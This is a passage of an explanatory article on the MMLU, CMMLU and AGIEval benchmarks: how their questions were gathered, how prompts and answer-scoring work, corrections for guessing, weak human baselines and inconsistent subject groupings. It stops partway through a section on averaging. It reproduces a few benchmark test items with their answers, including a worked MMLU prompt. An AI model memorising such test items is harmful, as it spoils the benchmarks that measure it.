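# MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval: what their subject scores measure and where they mislead when models are compared

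## What are MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval, and how is a model scored on them?

MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval are benchmarks, fixed sets of exam questions that developers use to measure how much academic and professional knowledge a language model has. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Most of the questions in all three benchmarks are multiple choice, so a program can mark them by checking the chosen letter against an answer key.

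*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the oldest of the three benchmarks. It has 15,908 questions in English, in 57 subjects that run from elementary mathematics to professional law. A subject is the smallest unit that gets its own score. Models had quickly mastered earlier tests, passing human level on GLUE, a 2018 set of language tasks, within a year. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore chose material that people have to study to learn, to test what models pick up from their training text. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 43.9%, and the three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than random guessing. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The group estimated expert level at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess, because some of the exams had no published statistics.

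CMMLU is a Mandarin Chinese counterpart to MMLU with 67 subjects. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *CMMLU* that translating MMLU would not be enough, because it leans towards Western and especially American culture. They built CMMLU with added subjects such as Chinese food culture and Chinese driving rules. The paper gives its size as both 11,528 and 11,582 questions. The counts for the subject groups add up to 11,582, so the smaller number probably has two digits swapped. Of the models they tested in 2023, GPT-4 scored highest at 71%, and most scored below 60%, the usual pass mark in Chinese exams.

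Microsoft's AGIEval (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions from exams that people sit, including China's college entrance exam (the Gaokao), the American SAT and law school admission test (LSAT), mathematics competitions, and the Chinese civil service and lawyer qualification exams. It divides them into 20 tasks, 12 listed as Chinese (4,731 questions) and 8 as English (3,331). Using official exams allowed a comparison with human candidates. Zhong and colleagues put the average test-taker at 67% and the top ones at 91%. They left out essays and other questions that need a human marker, but kept fill-in-the-blank questions, which affect the scoring described below.

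### What the model receives

Evaluation code is the program that builds the input, reads off the model's answer and computes the score. It turns each question into a piece of text, the prompt, which the model then continues. An MMLU prompt opens with a line that names the subject. Up to five solved questions from the same subject follow, then the open question, then the word "Answer:". Here is such a prompt for High School Mathematics, with one solved question instead of five and with the wording of both questions condensed from examples by Hendrycks and colleagues:

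```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics.

Count the whole numbers from 25 to 100.
A. 75
B. 76
C. 22
D. 23
Answer: B

4 daps = 7 yaps; 5 yaps = 3 baps. 42 baps = how many daps?
A. 28
B. 21
C. 40
D. 30
Answer:
```

The right continuation is "C", because 42 baps make 70 yaps and 70 yaps make 40 daps.

A few-shot prompt includes solved questions, and a zero-shot prompt does not. MMLU has five fixed examples for each subject, so that every model gets the same ones. The examples give the model little new knowledge and mainly show it the pattern of a question, four options and a single letter.

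CMMLU works the same way in Chinese. The prompt opens with the subject name and a request to give the correct option directly, and it ends with 答案是：("the answer is:"). If five examples would make the prompt too long for a model, the code drops the longest ones.

Zhong and colleagues ran AGIEval zero-shot and few-shot, each with and without chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers. Zero-shot chain of thought takes two steps. The code first adds "Let's think step by step" to the question and collects the model's explanation. It then sends the question again with that explanation and asks for the answer.

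Even MMLU has no single agreed layout. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, compared three evaluation programs. The original MMLU code used the layout above. Stanford's program, HELM, put "Question:" before each question. An early 2023 version of the program maintained by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, left out the subject line and put "Choices:" above the options.

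### Three ways to read off an answer

Hendrycks and colleagues scored models by taking the most probable answer letter. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "Answer:", the code compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" and takes the letter with the highest as the model's answer. Suppose the prompt above yields 0.10 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.08 for D. The model's answer is C, which is correct, so it gets the point. It would get the point even if an unrelated word had a probability of 0.30 and the model, left to itself, would have written that word, because the code ignores everything except the four letters. Hugging Face gives an example in which the most likely next word is "Zygote" and the model still scores.

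Evaluation code can instead let the model write freely and search the text for a letter. Li and colleagues did this for closed models such as ChatGPT, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) they could not access. They extracted the letter with regular expressions (search patterns for text). HELM was stricter and required the generated text to match the correct letter, so "Zygote" earns nothing. Free writing allows chain of thought, which the single-letter method does not. However, a correct answer counts as wrong if the model words it in a way that the search patterns miss.

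The remaining method compares whole options. The code takes each option in full, for instance "C. 40", and works out how probable the model finds that entire string as a continuation of the prompt. It does so by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

score of an option = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Here n is the number of tokens in the option, and each p is the probability of a token given everything before it. Every extra token adds a negative number, so a long option tends to score lower than a short one. Some code therefore divides the sum by n. For example, if one option has three tokens with probability 0.5 each and another has one token with probability 0.2, the sums of natural logarithms are −2.08 and −1.61, so the short option scores higher. Dividing by n gives −0.69 and −1.61, so the long option scores higher. The early EleutherAI program scored MMLU by full options,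 and Li and colleagues tried a closely related method on CMMLU.

Developers usually score a base model by the answer letter it gives the highest probability. A base model has learned only to predict text and has not yet been tuned to follow instructions, so if it writes freely, it may ramble or continue with another exam question without ever giving a letter. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters always produces an answer, takes one prediction per question and needs no search patterns to find the answer in the text. Li and colleagues tried all three methods on CMMLU and found this one the most effective. They also found that solved examples help base models but not tuned ones, as one would expect if the examples mostly convey the format.

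Restricting the choice to four letters has drawbacks too. Hugging Face points out that it gives the model a hint, and perhaps helps weak models too much. It also requires the model's probabilities, which anyone can compute for a model with open weights but companies do not always provide for closed models. A closed model and an open one may therefore have been scored on MMLU by different methods, and the choice of method alone can shift a score by many points.

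### Accuracy and the guessing floor

Whatever the method, the basic score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Random guessing gets 25% on average on MMLU and CMMLU, which have four options per question, and 20% on five-option questions like those on the LSAT. On fill-in questions, the answer has to match the key, so guessing gets close to zero. AGIEval mixes these formats, and two of its tasks, with 1,118 questions in total, are fill-in mathematics.

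A standard correction removes the floor. Assume that a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives:

s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

After correction for guessing, an accuracy of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. On five-option questions, it becomes 62.5%. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU falls to about 25%.

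AGIEval's Gaokao mathematics questions come in both multiple-choice and fill-in formats, so they show how much the guessing floor can distort a comparison. With few-shot prompts, ChatGPT scored 31.3% on the multiple-choice questions and 5.9% on the fill-in ones, about a fivefold difference. Correcting for guessing lowers the multiple-choice score to 8.4%, which removes most of that difference. The same correction narrows the gap for GPT-4, lowering its multiple-choice score from 39.9% to 19.9%, compared with 11.0% on the fill-in questions. Some of the remaining gap may come from the questions themselves, since the two tasks contain different problems.

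The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two of the four options guesses right half the time, and the formula counts part of that success as full knowledge. Among models that take the same four-option test, the correction widens every gap by a third but never changes the order. It matters when someone compares or averages scores from tests with different numbers of options.

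Published scores are nearly always plain accuracy, which gives zero for both a wrong answer and a missing one, so guessing can only help. The most-probable-letter method forces a guess on every question anyway. Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer on a question with k options. For a model that answers everything, this rule gives the same result as the correction for chance. With four options, 70 right and 30 wrong answers give 70 − 10 = 60. Plain accuracy also doesn't measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues measured this separately and found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

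### Who still reports the scores

In 2026 the three tests appear together mainly in developers' reports on base models, and the clearest examples are Chinese. Tencent released the weights of its Hy4 flash models in November, including a base model without any tuning for conversation, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯Hy4 flash正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. Local Model Watch's *Tencent Hy4-flashシリーズ公開* (2026), a Japanese post on the release, reproduces scores from Tencent's model card, the description that a developer publishes with a model. Baidu gives the same kind of results in its *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026). Both companies also tested base models from competitors:

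| Base model | Tested by | MMLU | CMMLU | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 flash Base | Tencent | 88.7 | 91.6 | English 75.4, Chinese 90.6 |
| Hy4 Base | Tencent | 91.6 | 93.1 | English 79.3, Chinese 91.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | Tencent | 91.1 | 90.7 | English 78.2, Chinese 89.8 |
| ERNIE 5.0-Base | Baidu | 90.6 | 89.7 | 80.2 |
| Kimi K2-Base | Baidu | 88.4 | 90.6 | 76.4 |

Tencent used five solved examples for MMLU and CMMLU and three for AGIEval, while Baidu used five for all three. Baidu also ran its tests on its own internal evaluation code. Because of these differences, the Tencent and Baidu rows can't be used to rank models against each other. The MMLU scores are all within about three points of one another and close to the 2020 estimate of expert level, so the test does little to distinguish the models.

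CMMLU in particular has become a test that Chinese companies report. LLM Reference's *CMMLU*, a page that collects published scores, lists 14 results, all from Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baichuan. One of the newest is a 90.0 for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, which Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes as the model after pre-training and before any further tuning. Baidu offers it as a starting point for other developers, so it makes sense to report its score on a broad test of knowledge.

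Researchers also still use the tests outside these companies' product launches. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), a study of models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, reports results on both MMLU and CMMLU.

Public rankings and comparisons of finished chat models now largely use other benchmarks. Hugging Face replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder revision, when it rebuilt its Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, in June 2024. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, it gave errors in MMLU's answers as one reason. It has since archived the leaderboard.

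Baidu's report likewise lists MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval for base models but drops all three when it compares the tuned ERNIE 5.0 with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading closed models of the time. That comparison keeps MMLU-Pro, on which GPT-5 scored 87.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 86.9%. Baidu chose the tests, so the table is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI and Google report for their own models.

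## Who wrote the questions, and how were they chosen?

Very few of the questions in MMLU, CMMLU and AGIEval were written for the benchmarks. Most came from websites, scanned documents and, for AGIEval, datasets that other researchers had already published. A question's origin affects how difficult it is, how far its answer key can be trusted, and whether a human score on the original exam is a fair comparison for a model's score.

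### MMLU: free questions from the web

Graduate and undergraduate students gathered MMLU's questions by hand from free sources online. Some are practice questions for exams such as the US Medical Licensing Examination and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many American graduate schools use for admission. Others come from material for undergraduate courses or readers of Oxford University Press books.

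Many subject names include a level, such as "High School" or "Professional", which reflects the source of the questions. Professional Psychology uses practice questions for the psychology licensing exam. High School Psychology has questions like those in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for college credit. The levels describe the people the questions were meant for, so a higher level isn't necessarily harder for a model. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 35.0% on College Mathematics but 29.9% on Elementary Mathematics.

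One MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, takes its questions from ETHICS rather than from an exam. Hendrycks and others built that dataset to test whether models can predict common moral judgements. Each question gives two short scenarios and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong. The four options are the possible combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong".

The collection has three parts:

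- The development set has 5 questions per subject, 285 in all. These are the solved examples in few-shot prompts.
- The validation set has 1,540 questions, which developers can use to choose settings before the real test.
- The test set has 14,079 questions, and the score comes from these alone.

The parts add up to 15,904, four fewer than the paper's stated total of 15,908. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people have, and the average is 247.

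Hendrycks and colleagues said they would publish a list of question sources, so that future developers could keep the questions out of their training data. They named several exams and publishers in the paper, but that isn't enough to trace an individual question to its source.

### CMMLU and two similar Chinese tests

Li and colleagues paid four annotators, all with at least an undergraduate education, 50 yuan an hour to collect CMMLU's questions and answers. The work took about 250 hours, which is a little over a minute per question if that is the total for all four people, or about five minutes if each of them worked 250 hours. Either way, the annotators had time to find, copy and tidy up questions, but hardly enough to work through each one and check its answer.

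The annotators used freely available material but looked for questions that were unlikely to be in a model's training data, including mock exams and questions from quiz shows. More than 80% of the questions came from PDF files, which the team converted to text with optical character recognition. A model is less likely to have already read questions from these files, but the software can misread characters, especially in formulas. Li and colleagues checked a 5% sample from each subject and estimated that about 2% of the questions had a wrong or missing answer.

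The CMMLU paper gives the benchmark's size as both 11,582 and 11,528 questions. Even if 11,582 is correct, it is unclear whether that figure includes the 335 solved examples. The paper's text says that each subject has at least 105 questions, including five solved examples, but the table that lists the same minimum describes its counts as the test set.

C-Eval and M3KE, two other Chinese benchmarks from 2023, follow the same general design. C-Eval has 13,948 questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional qualifications. In *C-EVAL*, Huang, Bai and colleagues explain that they avoided national exams because those exam papers circulate widely online. They used mock exams and local school exams instead, and got permission to include about 2,000 questions from a website that does not offer them free to the public. They keep the answers to the test questions private, so developers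 must upload their model's answers to the C-Eval website to get a score. CMMLU's answers are public, which lets anyone run the test but also train a model on it.

M3KE concentrates on school and university exams. Li and colleagues count 31 of its 71 subjects as STEM (44%), compared with 20 of C-Eval's 52 (38%) and 17 of CMMLU's 67 (25%). If each subject counts equally, a model that is strong in mathematics and science but weak elsewhere would therefore tend to look better on M3KE than on CMMLU.

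The three Chinese tests have few questions in common. Li and colleagues put the answer options in a standard order, removed punctuation and searched for identical text. They found 74 CMMLU questions (0.6% of the test) in C-Eval and 158 (1.4%) in M3KE. The real overlap is probably larger, because this method misses questions that were reworded even slightly.

### AGIEval: official exams, often at second hand

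Zhong and colleagues criticised MMLU for not stating its sources clearly, which left it uncertain whether the questions were of professional quality. They argued that official exams are a better basis because these already set recognised standards for people. Millions of people sit some of these exams every year, including about 12 million for the Gaokao.

Zhong and colleagues themselves collected only the Gaokao and SAT questions, from public websites. These make up 11 of AGIEval's 20 tasks but only 31% of its questions (2,506 of 8,062). The rest come from datasets that other researchers had already published, and some of those questions never appeared in an official exam.

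Of the reused questions, those from the LSAT have the clearest origin. They come from exams held between 1991 and 2016 and were taken from two earlier papers. *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes one LSAT collection, AR-LSAT, as 2,064 five-option puzzles about ordering, grouping and allocating things. AGIEval has 230 questions of this type, along with 510 on logical reasoning and 260 on reading comprehension.

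The 2,000 questions for the Chinese lawyer qualification exam are much less official. They come from *JEC-QA*, a dataset that a different group (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) built from 2,700 real exam questions and 30,371 practice exercises from websites. Removing duplicates left 26,365 questions, so at most about a tenth of the dataset can be real exam questions. JEC-QA's test set was not public, so AGIEval uses 1,000 questions from the training set for each of two types, legal concepts and case analysis. The share of real exam questions among those 2,000 could be higher or lower than a tenth.

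About half of the questions in JEC-QA have more than one correct option. Four options allow 15 possible combinations, so a blind guess on such a question succeeds about 7% of the time instead of 25%. This would explain why ChatGPT, given no solved examples, scored below 25% on the two law tasks (21.1% and 22.0%).

AGIEval's civil service questions come from *LogiQA*, a set of logic problems from China's national civil service exam. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) had five professional English speakers translate the Chinese questions and three proofreaders check the results. AGIEval includes 651 of these questions in each language. Almost a fifth of its English questions are therefore translations from a Chinese exam, which matters when comparing its Chinese and English averages.

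AGIEval labels another task, with 254 mathematics questions, as GRE and GMAT (the business school admission test). These questions come from AQuA-RAT, which Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) described in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They started with 34,202 problems of the kind found in such exams and on test preparation websites. They then paid crowd workers to write similar problems, which added 70,318 more. Some workers changed little more than the numbers. Crowd workers, rather than examiners, therefore wrote about two thirds of AQuA-RAT. *MathQA* (2019), a later cleaned-up version, lists incorrect solutions among the faults in the original data.

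The last reused source is MATH, a dataset of 12,500 problems from American school competitions such as the AMC and AIME. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, added a worked solution to each problem. AGIEval uses a sample of 1,000.

AGIEval documents its sources more fully than MMLU does, but contrasting its official exams with MMLU's unstated sources exaggerates the difference. The law and AQuA-RAT tasks, which make up 28% of AGIEval, draw largely on practice material much like MMLU's. The documentation does help with the Gaokao questions, because Zhong and colleagues recorded the year of each exam and could test models separately on questions newer than the models' training data.

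AGIEval has no development set like MMLU's. For few-shot prompts, Zhong and colleagues took solved examples from the older datasets' training sets where they could, and set aside a few of their own Gaokao and SAT questions.

### What the human scores measure

MMLU's lower human score, 34.5%, comes from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Corrected for guessing, the score means they knew the answer to about 13% of the questions.

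Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, based partly on guesses and partly on 95th-percentile scores (better than 95% of candidates) on the original exams. For the medical licensing exam, that score was about 87%. A single person is unlikely to reach 89.8% on the whole benchmark, because they would have to rank in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, accounting and dozens of other fields. The medical candidates also sat the real exam, while MMLU uses practice questions for it. A model that scores 90% has therefore reached a rough target, but nobody has shown that it matches specialists on the same questions.

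For CMMLU, Li and colleagues used the 60% pass mark instead of human results.

AGIEval gives an average and a top human score for every task, but these come from very different groups of people:

| Source of questions | Tasks | Questions | "Average" human (%) | "Top" human (%) | Basis of the human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | 9 | 2,080 | 64–73 | 85–96 | Exam marks, rescaled |
| SAT | 2 | 426 | 66 | 94 | Exam marks, rescaled |
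| LSAT | 3 | 1,000 | 56 | 91 | Exam marks, rescaled |
| JEC-QA | 2 | 2,000 | 71 (concepts), 58 (cases) | 78 (concepts), 85 (cases) | Earlier study |
| LogiQA | 2 | 1,302 | 86 (English), 88 (Chinese) | 95 (English), 96 (Chinese) | Three postgraduates |
| AQuA-RAT | 1 | 254 | 85 | 100 | GRE and GMAT marks, rescaled |
| MATH | 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 90 | One student for each figure |

Zhong and colleagues converted the marks of the median candidate and of a candidate in the top 1% to percentages of full marks. These differ from the percentage of correct answers. SAT scores, for example, run from 400 to 1600, so the lowest possible score would still come out at 25%. The converted marks also describe whole exams, not individual tasks. All three LSAT tasks have the same human average of 56%, and both SAT tasks have 66%. The multiple-choice and fill-in parts of Gaokao mathematics share an average of 73%,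 even though the fill-in part is probably harder for people too, since they can't guess.

The LogiQA figures come from three postgraduate students who each answered 500 questions. They averaged 86% on the English version. For the "top" score, Liu and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least one of the three got it right. AGIEval reports this combined score in the same column as the scores of the top 1% of Gaokao candidates, although no one student achieved it.

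For the lawyer exam, *JEC-QA* reports scores of 81% for skilled people and 64% for unskilled people. AGIEval's two "average" scores have a mean close to 64%, so they probably come from the unskilled group. If so, they are a poor guide to how the average candidate, who has studied law, would score.

The MATH figures are the weakest, and Zhong and colleagues relied on them to report that GPT-4 had surpassed average human performance in mathematics competitions. Hendrycks, Burns and their co-authors gave 20 random problems to six university students, who had an hour and could not use a calculator. The students scored 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 out of 20. The student who scored 8 did not like mathematics, and one of the two who scored 18 had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhong and colleagues used the lowest score, 40%, as the human average and the medallist's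 90% as the top, so GPT-4's 47.7% counted as above average. The six students' mean was 72%, well above GPT-4's score. The published conclusion therefore depends on one student's result, though even six students are too few to settle the matter, and none was a typical competition entrant chosen at random.

*AGIEval* cautions that its human scores are only an approximation. *Soohak* (2026), a newer benchmark of advanced mathematics, shows a better way to collect such scores. Five teams, ranging from students with olympiad experience to researchers with doctorates, worked on 79 problems that the models also faced. The paper reports each team's score separately from the share of problems that the teams solved between them, so a reader can see which kind of person a model has overtaken.

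### What is lost when a program does the marking

All three benchmarks leave out whatever a program can't mark reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because there was no standard way to score free writing. Leaving out essays could matter a lot for AGIEval's law tasks. According to *JBE-QA* (2025), the Japanese bar exam uses multiple-choice questions to test legal knowledge and reasoning, and essays to test the analysis and argument that legal practice requires. Its dataset, which is similar to AGIEval's law tasks, includes only the multiple-choice questions.

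Test builders also drop exam questions that depend on pictures or layout. Liu and colleagues began with 13,918 civil service questions and kept 8,678. They removed duplicates and questions that had images or tables, did not have exactly four options, or depended on underlined text or on putting sentences in order. Huang and colleagues left middle-school Chinese out of C-Eval because that exam consists mostly of written answers. When a question had more than four options, they deleted wrong ones at random, which makes a correct guess more likely than in the original exam.

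For these reasons, a high score on the remaining questions doesn't show that a model would pass the exam. Suppose that multiple-choice questions carry a share w of the marks and written answers carry the rest. If a model scores m on the first part and e on the second, its total is:

total = w × m + (1 − w) × e

With w = 0.5 and m = 80%, the total could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on the written answers. If the pass mark is 60%, the model needs at least 40% on the written part, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The model might well manage it, since language models can write essays, but someone has to mark the essays to find out. Zhong and colleagues mention that Choi and colleagues tested ChatGPT on law-school essays in 2023.

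AGIEval's SAT and LSAT scores are easier to compare with real exam results, because the scored parts of both exams are mostly multiple-choice questions. Across AGIEval's three LSAT tasks combined, GPT-4 got 71.5% of the questions right without being shown solved examples, compared with 56% for the median candidate. The claim that it beat the average person is reasonable here, even though the questions span 25 years of exams and no candidate ever sat them as one paper.

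A person has to pass each exam separately, so an average across subjects is a poor substitute for a pass mark. GPT-4 averaged 71% on CMMLU, well above a 60% pass mark, but Li and colleagues found that it did only slightly better than chance on ancient Chinese and actuarial science.

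## What is inside the averages for humanities, social sciences, STEM and other subjects?

An average across subjects also depends on which subjects it includes and how much each one counts. MMLU and CMMLU both sort their subjects into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other". The groups differ in size, and the two benchmarks put different subjects in them. AGIEval has no subject groups.

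### The four MMLU groups

Hendrycks and colleagues put each of the 57 subjects into one group. They define the humanities as disciplines that rely on qualitative analysis rather than scientific experiments. Social science covers human behaviour and society. "Other" contains subjects that fit nowhere else or lack thousands of free questions online, so it partly reflects what the students who collected the questions could find.

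Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, list the number of test questions in every subject. Their total is 14,042, which is 37 fewer than the MMLU paper gives, and it comes from the version that EleutherAI's evaluation program loads. Adding up their counts gives the following picture:

| Group | Subjects | Questions | Share of test | Main topics, with number of questions |
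|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | 33.5% | Law 1,763; moral questions and philosophy 1,552; history 930; logic 289; world religions 171 |
| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | 21.9% | Psychology 1,157; economics 742; politics and security 538; sociology 201; geography 198; human sexuality 131; public relations 110 |
| STEM | 19 | 3,153 | 22.5% | Mathematics and statistics 1,064; physics and astronomy 640; biology 454; computing 412; chemistry 303; electrical engineering 145; anatomy 135 |
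| Other | 13 | 3,107 | 22.1% | Medicine and health 1,505; Miscellaneous 783; business 719; global facts 100 |

Professional Law, with 1,534 questions, and Moral Scenarios, with 895, make up about 52% of MMLU's humanities questions. History supplies a fifth, and the group has no literature, art or language subject. If every question counts equally, a 10-point gain on Professional Law alone raises the humanities average by 3.3 points, while the same gain on Jurisprudence, with 108 questions, raises it by 0.2. A high humanities score therefore mostly reflects performance on American bar exam questions and short moral scenarios.

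"Other" is the most mixed group. Nearly half of it is medicine and health, including Professional Medicine and Nutrition. Just under a quarter is business (accounting, marketing, management and business ethics). Most of the rest comes from one subject, Miscellaneous, which covers agriculture, pop culture and Fermi estimation (rough calculation of unknown quantities). A model could gain several points on "other" by improving at trivia but not at medicine, or the reverse.

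The two remaining groups are more even, but their labels describe topics rather than kinds of thinking. One Econometrics question, in the social sciences, gives the equation yₜ = 0.2 + 0.4yₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where u is random noise with a mean of zero, and asks for the long-run mean of y. The answer is 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.33. A Computer Security question, in STEM, needs no calculation and asks why virus scanners missed attacks that used a well-known software flaw. These examples don't show whether the four groups measure different abilities.

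### Where Anatomy belongs

The MMLU paper lists Anatomy under STEM, and the table above follows it. Widely used evaluation code puts Anatomy under "other" with the rest of medicine, which leaves 3,018 questions in STEM and 3,242 in "other".

The paper's scores fit the second arrangement better, with Anatomy in "other". GPT-3 scored 40.8% on humanities, 50.4% on social sciences, 36.7% on STEM and 48.8% on "other". Weighting these by the number of questions gives 43.75% if Anatomy is in STEM and 43.87% if it is in "other". The paper prints 43.9%. Rounding in the group scores can move the result by at most 0.05 points, so only the second figure matches. The same calculation for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model in the same table, gives 48.79% or 48.93%, against a printed 48.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues almost certainly counted Anatomy as "other" when they calculated the scores, regardless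 of where their list of subjects puts it.

The effect on a group score is small, but it can matter when someone compares STEM scores from two sources that include different subjects. If a model scores 20 points higher on Anatomy than on the other STEM questions, including Anatomy raises its STEM average by about 0.9 points.

### The same labels in CMMLU

Li and colleagues used the same four group names for CMMLU but sorted several subjects differently:

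| Subject | Group in MMLU | Group in CMMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
| Professional Accounting, Management, Marketing, Business Ethics | Other | Social sciences |
| Virology | Other | STEM |
| Global Facts | Other | Humanities |
| Computer Security | STEM | Other |
| Human Sexuality | Social sciences | Other |

The four business subjects make up 21% of CMMLU's social science questions and none of MMLU's. A model that is good at accounting therefore gets a higher "other" average on MMLU but a higher social science average on CMMLU.

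CMMLU's paper is also inconsistent about its groups. Its list of subjects labels 22 of them as STEM, but its summary table and scores use only 17. The other five (Clinical Knowledge, College Medicine, Professional Medicine, Nutrition and Computer Security) are counted as "other" in the scores. GPT-4's published results confirm this, because its four group scores reproduce its overall score of 70.95% with 17 STEM subjects but would give 70.2% with 22.

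Anyone who rebuilds the groups from the list of subjects will therefore get a different STEM score. GPT-4 scored 65.2% on STEM and 74.8% on "other". If it did about as well on the five disputed subjects as on "other" overall, moving them to STEM would raise its STEM score to about 67.4%.

Subject groups with the same name cover different material in different benchmarks. CMMLU's humanities include Arts, Chinese Literature and Marxist Theory, none of which has a counterpart in MMLU. One humanities question is about who wrote the novel *Moment in Peking*. CMMLU's social sciences include Ancient Chinese, Modern Chinese and Elementary Chinese, three language subjects that make up 15% of the group's questions. Its STEM group ranges from college mathematics to everyday knowledge, such as why an oil tanker drags an iron chain along the road (to carry static electricity to the ground).

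The social science averages in MMLU and CMMLU therefore cover different subjects, and the tests are in different languages. A lower score on CMMLU doesn't by itself show that a model knows less social science in Chinese than in English.

### China-specific subjects are spread over three groups

CMMLU's paper prints a fifth column of scores next to the four groups, headed "China-specific". It covers subjects that exist only in China or whose answers differ elsewhere, such as Chinese Driving Rule and Traditional Chinese Medicine. This is a second label on subjects that already belong to a group. Of the 15 subjects, nine are social sciences, four are "other" and two are humanities. None is STEM. (The paper's text speaks of 16 subjects, probably because one of its charts also includes Education.)

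Averaging the five columns counts these 15 subjects twice. For GPT-4 it gives 70.06% instead of the published 70.95%.

A less obvious trap is to compare a model's China-specific score with its overall score. STEM was the hardest group for every model that Li and colleagues list, and the overall average includes it while the China-specific one does not. A fairer comparison sets the China-specific subjects against the 35 subjects that are neither STEM nor China-specific. The published averages are enough to work this out for GPT-4 and for Baichuan2-13B, the best Chinese model in the 2023 tests:

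| Model | All 67 subjects | 17 STEM subjects | 15 China-specific subjects | Remaining 35 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.9 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 75.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 61.9 | 48.4 | 63.5 | 67.8 |

Baichuan2-13B scores slightly higher on China-specific subjects than it does overall, but 4.4 points lower than it does on the remaining 35 subjects. GPT-4 scores about 5 points lower on China-specific subjects than it does overall, and about 10 points lower than on the remaining 35. The comparison with the remaining 35 still supports Li and colleagues' observation that Chinese models lose less on China-specific subjects, but these subjects were harder than comparable ones for both models.

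### AGIEval's tasks and its four hand-graded skills

Zhong and colleagues report a score for each of their 20 tasks and an overall average, with no averages by field in between. The tasks can be sorted by content as follows:

| Content | Tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese law | 2 | 2,000 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 1,943 |
| Logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam | 2 | 1,302 |
| LSAT reasoning and reading | 3 | 1,000 |
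| Chinese and English language exams | 3 | 758 |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 3 | 617 |
| History and geography | 2 | 442 |

Sorting AGIEval's tasks into MMLU's groups would be misleading. AGIEval's table of tasks lists the three LSAT tasks as "Law-Analytics", "Law-Logic" and "Law-Reading", but the LSAT is an admission test for people who have not yet studied law. One of its puzzles asks how to arrange eight books on three shelves under a set of conditions. Of AGIEval's five law tasks, only the two Chinese ones test knowledge of law. Averaging all five as "law" would combine GPT-4's 33.4% and 31.1% on the Chinese legal questions with its 85.9% on LSAT reading.

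Instead of grouping tasks by field, Zhong and colleagues tried to find out which skills ChatGPT lacked. They had ChatGPT write out its reasoning without any solved examples, then took a sample of 100 wrong answers per task. Doctoral students and professional researchers read the explanations and gave each one a 1 or a 0 on up to four dimensions:

- Understanding: whether the model grasped the meaning of the question and its context.
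- Knowledge: whether it recalled the right outside facts or formulas.
- Reasoning: whether its steps, or its idea for solving the problem, were correct.
- Calculation: whether it worked out the given formulas correctly.

The graders skipped dimensions that did not apply, such as outside knowledge on the LSAT. They found that ChatGPT usually understood the questions. It knew the formulas for mathematics and logic tasks but often lacked specific knowledge of law, biology and physics. Reasoning was its weakest dimension. In one explanation, it treated "if Kayne gets a post, so does Jaramillo" and "if Jaramillo gets a post, so does Kayne" as the same rule. Its calculations were better in mathematics than in chemistry and biology, where it had trouble substituting chemical elements for variables.

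These grades describe only wrong answers, so they can't be read like the scores for MMLU's groups. A high grade for understanding means that the model's mistakes usually had some other cause, not that it understood a high share of all questions. A better model could get a lower grade if it solved the easier questions and left only the most confusing ones for the graders. The figure of 100 wrong answers per task can't be right for every task, because ChatGPT's published accuracy implies only about 46 wrong answers on the 206 SAT English questions and about 48 on the 306 Gaokao English questions.

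### Two ways to average

Suppose a benchmark has S subjects. Subject i has nᵢ questions, and the model answers cᵢ of them correctly, so its accuracy on that subject is aᵢ = cᵢ / nᵢ.

The question-weighted average, also called the micro average, pools all the questions:

question-weighted average = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_S) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_S)

The subject-weighted average, or macro average, is the plain mean of the subject scores:

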